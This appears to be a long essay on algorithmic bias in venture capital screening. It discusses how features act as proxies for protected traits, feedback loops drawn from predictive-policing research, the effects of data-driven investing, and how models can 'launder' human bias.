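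A feature can pass the test and still harm a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz imagine a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have access to tests for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so it is a proxy for genetic information. Most of the customers who pay more may be Black, but membership would predict claims just as well after the insurer accounted for race, so Prince and Schwarcz would not call it a proxy for race.

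The elite school in the example above fails their test. Investors funded 10% of men and 5% of women whether or not they had attended the school, so it doesn't help predict funding once the founder's gender is known.

Real features usually predict funding partly in their own right and partly by standing in for gender or ethnicity. Suppose investors had funded 16% of men from elite schools and 8% of other men, along with 8% of women from elite schools and 4% of other women. Within each gender, elite graduates are twice as likely to get funding. A model given only the school would estimate rates of 15.5% and 6.9%, a ratio of 2.25. Most of the school's predictive power is therefore independent of gender, but the ratio exceeds 2 because men make up a larger share of the elite graduates than of the other founders.

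Whether such a school is a proxy depends on how strictly the term is defined. Hellman, also a law professor, takes Prince and Schwarcz to mean that a feature is a proxy only if it predicts entirely through the protected attribute. She objects that a postcode would then not be a proxy for race when a bank uses it to predict repayment, because postcodes also reflect income and wealth. Yet many people consider this a standard example of a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz's own definition requires only that the feature's usefulness come "at least in part" from the connection, so both the postcode and the mixed school could qualify. This looser definition avoids her objection, but it makes being a proxy a matter of degree and sets no threshold.

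The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson defines proxies by their history instead. In the account that Hellman quotes, a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against their group. A postcode is a proxy if past discrimination explains who lives there, even if it no longer correlates with race. This account works well for the bank example, but Hellman notes that it probably fails for a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, who would seek each other's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

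US constitutional law uses a third test, based on intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that preferred veterans for state jobs, when about 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that the law would be sex discrimination only if legislators had chosen the preference because it disadvantaged women, not merely despite that effect. By this standard, a trained model contains hardly any proxies unless somebody put them there on purpose.

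Hellman thinks that each account describes one real use of the word "proxy" and that the word alone can't show which is right. She argues that people want to know whether to treat a decision based on the feature as if it were based on the protected attribute. If a feature is called a proxy in this sense, the decision needs a much stronger justification, but it isn't necessarily wrong.

Hellman's question depends on what discrimination is. Suppose an investor sincerely rejects gender as a reason but, without noticing it, finds the same answers less convincing from a woman. He has discriminated if discrimination means that the founder's gender caused him to treat her differently, but not if it means acting for a reason he accepts as his own. Hellman holds the causal view, so a model can use proxies even though it has no reasons of its own. She also holds that the law protects traits such as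 race and sex because treating people differently based on these traits is more likely to demean them than sorting them by, say, the first letter of their surname.

**Prior exits.** A founder who has already sold a company or taken one public looks like a safe choice on the merits. Ihlamur (2026) examined this in *When Career Data Runs Out*, using the public half of VCBench, the set of anonymous founder profiles described earlier. In the training data, founders with no earlier exit succeeded 8.5% of the time, and those with one exit succeeded 22.8% of the time. Founders with two exits succeeded 60% of the time, though the published figures imply that there were only about five of them.

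Gender can't explain a difference of that size. Even if every founder with an exit were a man, and a fifth of the founders without one were women who never succeeded, gender alone would make the first group only 1.25 times as successful as the second, while the actual ratio is 2.7. By the statistical test, a prior exit mainly predicts success in its own right. The VCBench label weakens this conclusion somewhat because it counts very large funding rounds as success, and investors may simply like to fund people who have had an exit.

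Johnson's account could lead to the opposite conclusion, since a woman may have no exit today because investors once refused to fund her over her gender. Prior exits can predict success accurately and still have this history. Anyone who accepts both points needs something like Hellman's approach, in which an investor may use a proxy if the justification is strong enough. Prior exits might meet that standard. Attendance at a prestigious university is less likely to, at least on these data. Ihlamur calls educational prestige alone "noise", and the failed founders whom the model wrongly picked had attended more prestigious institutions, on average, than the successful ones it picked correctly. That comparison is weak evidence, however, because the validation data include only 81 successes.

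A model can rely too heavily on even a justified feature. In the validation data, 68 of the 81 successful founders had no earlier exit. A firm that required one would miss most of the successful founders, along with nearly everyone who had not yet had the chance to build and sell a company.

In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan gives the example of an algorithm that ignores sex but penalises employees for taking parental leave. A model trained on founders' career dates could similarly penalise founders for years without a job.

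The statistical test compares founders of the same gender. If men with a career gap got funding as often as other men, and women with a gap as often as other women, the gap would be purely a proxy for gender. If founders of both genders did worse after a gap, it might carry information of its own, for example about out-of-date contacts.

The test can fail here, though. Suppose investors are biased against mothers but not against other women. Women with a gap then get less funding than women without one, so the gap still predicts funding after the model accounts for gender. The test would treat the gap as at least partly an independent predictor, even though its whole effect comes from prejudice. Detecting this would require data on who has children, which deal databases don't record.

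Johnson's account requires a different kind of evidence, about why the women stopped working. A gap originates in discrimination if it began when an employer pushed a pregnant woman out, but may not if it began because a couple could afford for either parent to stay at home. The database can't distinguish these cases because it shows the same two dates for both.

Hellman argues that refusing to hire anyone in a wheelchair should count as discrimination against disabled people, whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or part of what disability is. A career gap for maternity leave is close to this case, but a gap for travel is not, and a model can't distinguish them if its data show only the missing year. An investor who wants to use career gaps fairly would have to ask the founder about hers, but can't do so if the score has already removed her from the list.

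## When a model's choices become the next model's data

If a model filters out a founder and the firm never meets her, the firm can't learn how its money would have helped her. When the firm retrains the model, her company appears in the data as unfunded, or not at all. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's choices shape the data that it or the next model learns from.

Researchers have studied feedback loops most closely in predictive policing. Police use past crime records to forecast where crime will happen next, and patrol there. The crimes they find on those patrols then become data for the next forecast.

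### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where people used drugs. They made the estimate by applying a national health survey to a simulated population with the same make-up as Oakland's. It suggested that people used drugs at similar rates across the city. But compared with other areas, the police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not White.

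Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of such software. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats each crime as a shock that makes others nearby more likely. For each small area it predicts

crime rate = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes in the area, of *θω*e^(−*ω* × days since the crime)

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, *θ* is how strongly one crime raises the forecast, and *ω* is how fast that effect fades. If *ω* is 0.1, the effect halves about every seven days. The next day, police patrol the areas with the highest forecasts.

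The algorithm does not use race as an input, but it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, even though estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. At this stage, its predictions did not affect the police records, so it could only copy patterns already in them. Lum and Isaac then simulated a feedback loop. They assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The algorithm then predicted a growing share of crime in the areas it was already targeting.

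The 20% figure was an assumption. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions. Lum answers other objections in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. One is that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Lum replies that drug crime was useful because a health survey offered an independent check on the police records. Another is that the survey estimate places drug use at people's homes, when some of it happens elsewhere. Lum replies that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the estimate, because even if the first records were a fair sample of all crime, extra recording in the targeted areas would soon make them unrepresentative. That is correct, but how soon depends on how much extra crime officers actually record.

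### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explained the loop with a simpler model. A town has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district it stands for. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. The other district can't gain a ball that day, however much crime happens in it.

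Suppose crime is equally common in both districts, but past patrols have left 30 red balls and 10 black ones. On average, the urn will still be 75% red years later, so the loop neither worsens nor corrects the old bias on average. In any single run, the red share settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting balls. An officer who instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin every morning would eventually learn that crime was equally common in both.

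If the districts do differ, the loop exaggerates the difference. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of days in A and 11% of days in B. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so B should get 11/21 of them, or 52.4%. If a share *x* of the balls is black, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11*x* / (0.11*x* + 0.10(1 − *x*))

When *x* is 0.5, the chance is 0.524, which is the right answer. But when *x* reaches 0.524, the chance rises to 0.548, and it stays above *x* until every ball is black, so in the long run the officer patrols only B.

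That could take a very long time, because the urn never loses a ball and so each recorded crime changes the proportions less than the one before. Leaving chance aside, an urn that began with ten balls of each colour would need about 30,000 recorded crimes before two-thirds of its balls were black.

The feedback loop runs faster if the system discards old crime records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in their urn model a 1% chance of disappearing every day and used the Oakland figures for two districts. Within 1,000 days, the model was sending officers only to the district with more crime, although that district should have received 56.7% of them.

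Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because the police hear about them wherever the officer is. If these reports count as much as the officer's own discoveries, B gets 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, barely more than it should. This assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally reliably. When the researchers simulated PredPol instead of the urn, it seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

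The correction is to discard records in proportion to patrols. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. He finds 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. If the police drop 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, they keep 9 and 9.9, the true ratio of 10 to 11. In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

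The police can apply this filter without changing the forecasting software. In simulations of a year of policing, PredPol's unfiltered forecasts varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right share. With the filter, they fluctuated around that share.

The correction works only if every district gets some patrols, because no weighting can recover crimes from a district where officers never go. Officers must also find crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they look harder in district A, the filtered records will still exaggerate its crime.

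### A field trial in Los Angeles

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed a trial that ran with real patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police from November 2011 to January 2013. Each day a division prepared two maps, each marking twenty boxes 500 feet square for extra patrols. An algorithm that Mohler had helped develop drew one map, and a police analyst drew the other. Officers received one of the two at random and didn't know who or what had drawn it.

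| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when the algorithm chose the boxes, but its boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill. The shares of arrests involving Black, Latino and White people didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either in the boxes or across whole divisions.

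This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't immediately make arrests across a division much more biased. The evidence from inside the boxes is weaker because there were few arrests there. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Chance could produce a difference of that size, but it could also hide a real one.

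The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so an algorithm with the same bias as the analysts would have passed. Brantingham and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the arrests were biased in the first place. They also lacked data on stops and searches that didn't end in an arrest.

The trial also could not detect a feedback loop, because the two maps alternated at random from day to day in the same streets, and a crime recorded on one of the algorithm's days could influence both maps the next week. To detect a loop, researchers would have to use the algorithm in some districts for years and keep it out of others. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, likewise point out that the trial didn't examine where patrols end up after long use.

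The Los Angeles and Oakland results are compatible. The Los Angeles algorithm forecast burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. Police discover much drug crime themselves. The urn model predicts a weaker feedback loop for reported crimes. Brantingham and colleagues say pessimism may be justified if a system forecasts arrests, or crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

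But victims' reports can introduce a different bias. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts differed in how often victims reported crimes. The crime forecasts placed too few hot spots in districts where victims reported less, even without patrols to create a feedback loop.

### Baltimore, and decisions since 2025

A feedback loop counts against adopting the software only if the existing method has a weaker loop. Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the places with the most recorded crime. They simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of officer numbers, crime types and reporting by residents.

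PredPol detected the largest share of crimes, on average, in seven of the eight combinations. In six, it also had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in policing relative to crime. But police coverage became less equal between neighbourhoods over time in all eight combinations with PredPol, compared with six with hot-spot policing based on the past month's crimes. PredPol might therefore lose its advantage over a longer period.

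The direction of the bias depended on the data. Patrols mostly shifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol was trained on aggravated assaults, and mostly towards White ones when it was trained on all crimes. The simulation treats recorded crime as if it were all crime and ignores any deterrent effect of patrols, so it can't show which neighbourhoods Baltimore's police would over-patrol. Still, the results show that one can't assume a loop will harm the group that was already worse off.

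Governments are still expanding police use of AI while campaigners try to stop some of it. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) reported that almost three-quarters of UK police forces used tools that try to predict crime, and that discriminatory data had gone into building them. That figure doesn't measure how strongly the tools' outputs feed back into their data. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on AI systems that profile people by risk, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

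The UK launched a national centre for police AI the same month. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) describes it as a way to speed up investigations and paperwork. On 25 November, the UK Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver their intended benefits. Its announcement, *New inquiry* (2026), mentions possible bias in facial recognition.

The US Border Patrol uses AI to search number-plate records for driving patterns it classes as suspicious, and flags those drivers for a stop. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, argues that software is starting to replace evidence as the reason for police action. If the results of these stops go back into the system, it will have the same problem as the urn, because officers learn little about the drivers it doesn't flag.

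### From patrols to investments

Investors, like police, see outcomes mainly where they act. An extra patrol mostly changes what the police record; it doesn't cause burglaries and may prevent some. An investment changes the outcome itself, because money helps companies succeed. If a model predicts that men's companies will do better and investors fund them as a result, the funding can make the prediction come true. The correction for patrols wouldn't fix this, because it adjusts for how often someone looked, and women's companies that failed for lack of money really did fail.

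The earlier example of 800 companies led by men and 200 led by women shows how such a loop develops. Investors at first fund 10% of the men and 5% of the women, although their companies are equally good. Suppose 1,000 similar companies look for money in each later round and investors always fund 90. Each new model is trained on the previous round and predicts success from the leader's gender alone. If funding raises a company's chance of success from 5% to 20%, the first model gives men a score of 6.5% and women 5.75%.

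What happens next depends on how investors use the scores. They might fund each group at a rate proportional to its score, or fund the highest scores first. The table shows the share of women who get funding.

| How investors use the scores | Chance of success without funding | At the start | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 5% | 5% | 8.1% | 8.8% |
| In proportion | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
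| Highest scores first | 5% or 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, the loop removes the bias, and women's share approaches the 9% that equal treatment would give everyone. Some companies succeed without investors and provide evidence that women's companies are as good as men's. These companies have the same effect as crimes reported by residents. In the middle row, there is no such evidence, and the original bias persists, as it did with the 30 red balls and 10 black ones. In the bottom row, even a small difference in scores shuts women out permanently.

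Real VC firms are closer to the bottom row, because most of the data-driven ones apply a cut-off. But if the model uses many features, the loop would mostly affect founders near that cut-off.

A loop can also start without any bias. Suppose a firm trains a model only on companies it has funded, and ten of these are led by women, each with a 20% chance of success. There is an 11% chance that all ten fail. If they do, a model that relied on this record alone would score women at zero. A firm that followed the model would fund no more women and never discover the mistake.

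The feedback loop is also slower in investing than in policing. In the simulations by Ensign and colleagues, PredPol retrained every day on the previous 180 days of crime. A firm that waited for exits before retraining its model could complete only about two cycles in twenty years. Predicting the next funding round instead shortens the cycle to about a year, but whether a company raises another round is a more biased label than whether it exits.

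A slow feedback loop does less damage each year but is harder to notice. By the time a firm could see that its model had been wrong about a group, the partners who approved the model might have left.

Investors who don't use software also create a feedback loop. They find companies through founders they have already backed, so a firm that has mostly funded men will probably hear mostly about other men. As in Baltimore, the useful comparison is between the model's loop and the existing human one. A model that searches public data for new companies could weaken the loop created by introductions, even if it creates another.

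### Familiar businesses in unfamiliar places

Bonelli (2023), in *Data-driven Investors*, found that after VC firms adopted data tools, they moved towards startups whose businesses resembled ones that investors had already tried. Within that group, they became better at avoiding failures. But they also became less likely to back the rare startup that achieved a major success.

In the HEC Paris interview *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, Bonelli explains that he measured resemblance by comparing the text of each startup's business description with those of earlier VC-backed startups in the same industry. Major successes were startups that went public or obtained highly cited patents.

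Firms that adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, so Bonelli looked for an outside event that pushed some of them towards it. When Amazon began renting out computing power, software and web companies became cheaper to start. Investors in those industries had more startups to sift through, which gave them more reason to automate. This makes it more likely that the tools caused the change. The evidence is still weaker than random assignment would provide, because cheap computing may also have changed what kinds of startups existed there.

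We would expect this result from models that learn from the past, because breakthrough companies are rare and unlike their predecessors, so old records contain few examples that help to recognise them. If firms then fund more of the familiar kind, the next set of records will contain even fewer unfamiliar companies. Bonelli's finding is consistent with this loop, but doesn't show that a later model narrowed the choice further.

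Crumling (2024), in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, found the opposite change when looking at places rather than businesses. Crumling studied 927 US firms between 2010 and 2022 and counted a firm as data-driven from the date it hired its first data specialist for finding and screening startups. After that hire, firms made about 15% more investments a year outside the main centres around San Francisco, San Jose, New York and Boston. In areas with 25 or fewer venture investments over the previous five years, the increase was about 60%.

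These percentages start from low numbers, so the increases amount to about half an extra investment per firm each year outside the centres, including 0.15 in the least active areas. Data-driven firms were also growing, which could explain some of the extra deals. To check this, Crumling looked at similar firms that had hired a venture partner, someone who helps find deals. Those firms also made more investments, but only in the main centres, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the data-driven firms' wider reach.

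Data-driven investments outside the centres failed more often than those inside them, but also more often led to a flotation or a valuation above $1 billion. This can be consistent with Bonelli's result because the comparisons differ. Bonelli asked whether firms picked fewer major successes after adopting the tools. Crumling compares places, and investments outside the centres could produce major successes more often than those inside them even if the firm's total number of major successes fell. The companies a model finds in new places can also be the same kinds of business as those in its training data.

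Neither finding is about founders' gender or ethnicity. Bonelli's measure compares businesses, and Crumling's results here concern location, although Crumling also collected data on founders' gender. The two changes could plausibly have opposite effects on women and ethnic minorities. Wider searches could help founders who have nobody to introduce them to investors, while a preference for familiar businesses could harm founders whose products serve customers that earlier investors ignored. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare the founders each firm backed before and after it adopted the tools.

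Crumling also found that after a data-driven firm invested in one of the least active areas, the area saw more funding rounds, VC-backed startups and investors than similar areas without such an investment. Part of this may be good forecasting, since data-driven firms tended to choose areas where people were already starting more companies. But if other investors take a deal as a signal, one firm's choice can change the records that other firms' models learn from. That could spread a bias, or help an overlooked group as it seems to have helped overlooked places.

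Models have probably had little influence so far on the records as a whole. Crumling counted 59 data-driven firms, whose data-driven investments made up 2,964 of the 62,020 in the sample, or about 5%. Any bias in those records comes overwhelmingly from people. The data-driven share will be higher in future training data as more firms use AI, and the risk of a feedback loop will grow most if those firms all buy similar data and train on similar labels.

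Founders may adapt as well. In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, Mazet Sonilhac asks whether investors' use of AI will lead entrepreneurs to start more companies that resemble past ones. Some founders already rewrite their websites for the software. Others might not apply, just as many Black business owners in the study by Fairlie and colleagues didn't ask for loans they needed because they expected to be refused. If women came to expect a model to reject them, fewer would apply, and the next model would have even fewer examples of women who succeeded.

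## What it means to launder a bias

A model launders a bias from past deals only if it obscures where the bias came from and people accept its scores as neutral. A firm could inherit the same bias from its deal data and openly admit it, which would not be laundering.

### The comparison with money laundering

The phrase goes back to a talk that programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave to social scientists in Berkeley in June 2016. The published text, Idle Words' *The Moral Economy of Tech* (2016), argues that programmers want control without having to answer for it. Because people can accuse them of rigging an ordinary algorithm, they have turned to machine learning, "an ingenious way of disclaiming responsibility for anything". Cegłowski compares this to "money laundering for bias". Willison (2019) quotes a later version about lending, which adds that companies blame algorithms to avoid rules that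 everyone else in the industry has to follow.

Rubel, Castro and Pham point out in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* that Cegłowski doesn't explain what laundering consists of. In money laundering, someone mixes illegal cash with the income of a legal business. Suppose a drug dealer owns a car wash that takes in $3,000 a day. If he adds $1,000 of drug money and declares $4,000, nobody who reads the accounts can tell which dollars came from drugs.

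Applied to bias, the comparison implies three conditions.

1. The source is tainted: people made decisions that put a group at an unjustified disadvantage.
2. A process carries at least part of that disadvantage into its output and hides where it came from.
3. Other people, or the investor who uses the output, accept it as clean.

In the earlier example of 1,000 startups, the model trained on biased funding decisions gives women a score of 0.05, half the score it gives men. Nothing in the number shows that it comes from partners' decisions to turn down 190 women, and a colleague who sees it may take it for a measurement of the company.

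A bias is laundered only if all of the conditions hold. If past investors were fair, there is no bias to launder. If the firm describes the score as "the chance that investors like our former partners would have funded this company", it hides nothing. If nobody believes the score, the laundering has failed. Experiments on blame and delegation can test how readily people believe such scores.

Bias also differs from cash in that laundering can change its amount. The Asian lender's model, for instance, had a smaller gap between men and women than the staff whose decisions it learned from. A model could halve investors' bias and still launder the rest. A founder might reasonably prefer that to the full bias of an openly biased partner, so a firm that launders some bias through a model does not necessarily treat founders worse than before.

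Rubel and colleagues think that what people launder is their own agency, meaning their responsibility for what they do. In their main example, the head of a university department wants to abolish a subject that some of her colleagues study. She could do it herself, but she appoints a committee of people who she knows want the same thing, and then tells her colleagues that the committee decided. By their definition, a person launders her agency if she

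- is responsible for some matter,
- gives another person or process a part in causing the result,
- credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability,
- thereby obscures her own part, and
- as a result fails to account properly for what happened.

A VC firm could do this with software if it tried five vendors' models and bought the one that would have picked the most of its past deals. It would be selecting the model that agrees most with the partners, much as the head of department selected her committee, while appearing to test for quality. Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a head who sets up a committee because she believes in democratic decisions, even though she can foresee the outcome. The second head isn't laundering anything, because she only has to explain her decision to set up the committee.

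The last condition in their definition is harder to apply to investors than to public bodies. VC firms rarely explain their refusals, and many people would say they don't have to. But a firm owes its limited partners an honest account of how it invests their money, and a founder can reasonably expect that it didn't reject her because of her gender. The three conditions for bias laundering don't require that anyone be entitled to an explanation, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

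### Inheritance, masking, mathwashing and fairwashing

Several related terms describe only part of this, or something slightly different.

| Term | Meaning | Needs a biased human judgment? | Needs intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited bias | A model disadvantages a group because the people it learned from did | Yes | No |
| Masking | Someone discriminates on purpose and hides it behind data | Yes, their own | Yes |
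| Mathwashing | Someone presents a result as objective because it involves mathematics | No | No |
| Fairwashing | Someone makes an unfair model look fair | No | Usually |

A model can inherit bias without laundering it. Lyonnet and Stern's model imitated French venture capitalists and inherited the investors' preference for men and elite graduates, but the researchers built it to expose those preferences. A company that sold the same model as a measure of startup quality would be laundering them.

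Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call this kind of deliberate discrimination "masking". *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) explained to the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law how it could work. An employer could search its data for features that reveal a protected attribute without appearing to, then base its hiring on them. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes another method, in which a firm deliberately hires the least productive minority applicants for a while and trains a model on their results. An investor who copied this method would have to lose money on weak companies for years.

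Masking is the deliberate use of a model to hide discrimination. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) consider it a smaller problem than unintentional discrimination, because discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a complicated method. The tools have become cheaper since 2015, which weakens the argument a little, but a prejudiced investor can still say that the team didn't convince him. A model can also hide a bias when nobody is trying to, because, as Barocas and Selbst add, the lack of intent can itself make the source of the discrimination unusually hard to identify.

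Mathwashing can occur without bias. A vendor whose scores are close to random is mathwashing if it advertises them as objective on the grounds that a neural network produced them. Such scores waste investors' time, but they launder a bias only if they carry one.

Fairwashing conceals how a model behaves, whereas laundering conceals where its bias came from. Suppose a firm's model relies heavily on whom a founder knows. The firm then builds a second, simpler model that uses only revenue and growth but reaches the same decision in most cases. If the firm uses the simpler model to explain its decisions to rejected founders, it is fairwashing the original model. This is true whether the unfairness came from biased investors or from a programming error.

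### Four invented investors

Suppose four investors each screen companies using a model's score and a cut-off. In each case, companies led by women are as good as those led by men but reach the cut-off half as often, because the model carries a human bias.

Victor doesn't want to fund women. He looks through his records for the features that best separate women from men, builds a model on those features, and tells rejected founders that the model applies the same criteria to everyone. This is masking, and it becomes laundering once someone believes him. He is to blame for both the discrimination and the deception.

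Diane has no such wish, but her analyst has mentioned that hardly any women reach the shortlist. She could check this in an afternoon by counting. In a batch of 1,000 companies, she would find that the model shortlisted 80 of the 800 led by men and 10 of the 200 led by women. If the model shortlisted both groups at the same rate, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one batch in twenty. The count wouldn't prove bias, because the women's companies might have been weaker, but it would give her a reason to look further. Diane never does the count, and she tells her limited partners that the model is objective.

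If someone accuses her, Diane can truthfully say that she didn't know. Rubel and colleagues would not excuse her, because they hold people responsible for what they could have found out under reasonable conditions. They discuss a similar denial by Facebook. In 2017, reporters found that its automated advertising system let them target ads at anti-Semites and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior executive, said the company "never intended or anticipated" this use. Rubel and colleagues believe her, but still count the case as laundering, because the denial doesn't explain why Facebook let the system run with so little supervision.

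Owen buys his scores from a vendor. He asks whether it has tested them for gender bias, and it wrongly reports that they are fair. He can't see the training data, so he trusts the report. The bias is there, its origin is hidden, and Owen himself accepts the score as clean. He is like a cashier at the car wash who puts the dealer's cash in the till without knowing what it is. The money is still laundered, but she is not to blame. The vendor is at fault if it knew about the bias or was careless. If it tested carefully and made an honest mistake, there may be laundering with nobody at fault.

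Owen's excuse won't last, though. He can count the women on his shortlists just as Diane can, and after a year in which few appear, he has reason to question the report.

A vendor may not foresee a particular score, but it chooses the label and decides how much to test the model before selling it. It might still argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would learn. The philosopher Andreas Matthias has argued that learning systems can create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such gaps exist, but warn that claiming one can itself be a way to launder agency.

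Ruth publishes her model, its label and its error rates for men and women. The error rates show that, among companies that later succeeded, the model had approved 60% of those led by men and 40% of those led by women. Ruth isn't laundering the bias, because anyone can see it. She may still be wrong to use the model, since being open about the bias doesn't help the women it rejects.

Publishing the error rates without stating the label could have misled people. Suppose the label is "was funded", and the model picks exactly the 80 men and 10 women whom investors had funded. Its error rate is zero for both groups, because only a departure from the investors' decisions counts as an error. A reader who saw equal error rates might conclude that the model was fair, when it had copied the investors' bias.

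Cegłowski's wording suggests that laundering is deliberate, since people disclaim responsibility or blame an algorithm for a reason. Rubel and colleagues also include inadvertent laundering in their definition, but leave open how much the lack of intent matters morally. It seems best to separate whether a bias has been laundered, which depends on the three conditions, from who is to blame, which depends on what each person knew or could have found out. A definition that required intent to discriminate would exclude Diane, who benefits most from plausible deniability because, unlike Victor, she doesn't have to lie about her reasons.

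An investor can also use a score without laundering anything by giving independent reasons for the decision. Rubel and colleagues cite the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge consulted a computer's estimate of his risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed this only because the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and it required written warnings about the limits of such estimates. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge that a judge might still invent the other grounds after seeing the estimate. An investment committee could follow the same rule for companies it discusses, but nobody writes down reasons for rejecting those that score below the cut-off.

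### Scorecards and gut feeling

Investors can launder a bias without machine learning. For *How Algorithms Can Diversify the Startup Pool*, Hernandez, Raveendhran and colleagues (2019) interviewed seven venture investors at six small to midsize firms. Many of them favoured a "CEO scorecard", on which they turned their impressions of a founder's "fit", "likability" and "passion" into numbers.

Some of these impressions depended openly on gender. One investor approved of two young women who were selling a product to young women, and said that two 22-year-old men from Stanford would probably have lacked "founder-market fit". The same reasoning would count against a woman who made products for men. Another investor based most of her decisions on whether she expected to enjoy working with the founders for years. A third worried that much of what investors call gut feeling "could just be prejudice".

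Suppose a firm marks founders out of ten on five criteria, including likability, and requires an average of at least 7. A founder who gets one 8 and four 7s averages 7.2 and passes. If that founder is a woman, and an investor takes two points off her likability mark for a manner he would have liked in a man, her average falls to 6.8 and she fails. The investment memo gives her average and the threshold, so a partner who reads only those numbers can't see the biased mark and may take the result as the product of a neutral procedure.

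The interviews don't show that this happened. Hernandez and colleagues didn't compare the marks that men and women received, and several investors knew how subjective the numbers were. One called personal connection "touchy, feely, fuzzy stuff that's hard to quantify". Investors who remember this when they read the total aren't deceiving themselves, though they may still deceive someone outside the firm.

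A scorecard can also expose bias because it produces separate marks to compare, which a decision made by gut feeling alone does not. If the firm keeps those marks, someone can check whether women get lower ones for likability than for criteria that depend less on taste.

Hernandez and colleagues recommend combining scorecards with algorithms, because investors trust a model more when they have some control over it. This could make laundering worse, since the model would use the investors' impressions as data and the investors would have more confidence in the result. But a model can sometimes correct such impressions. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A model that includes each student's race can learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. A model could correct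 likability marks in the same way, but only if it had the founder's gender and a label that didn't depend on the same investors' opinions.

### Whether a model is easier to inspect than a mind

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that, with the right rules, algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove. If a partner turns down a woman after a meeting, nobody can repeat the meeting with a man in her place. The partner may lie about his reasons or may not know them. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found recruiters spend an average of six seconds on a résumé, and how recruiters weigh what they see is still largely unknown. With a model, an investigator can change one fact about a founder and see at once whether the result changes.

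The argument rests on a distinction between the finished model, called the screener, and the process that produces it, called the trainer. People choose the label, the available features, and the training procedure, including which past cases to use. The screener then follows mechanically from those choices. If women score lower than men, an investigator can work out how much of the gap comes from each choice and how much from real differences between the groups. In the earlier example in which funding had no effect on success, changing the label from "was funded" to "succeeded" removed the whole gap, so the label caused all of it.

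An outsider with the same data can also train another model to predict the same label. If that model does much better than the firm's, the firm may have sabotaged its own model or built it carelessly.

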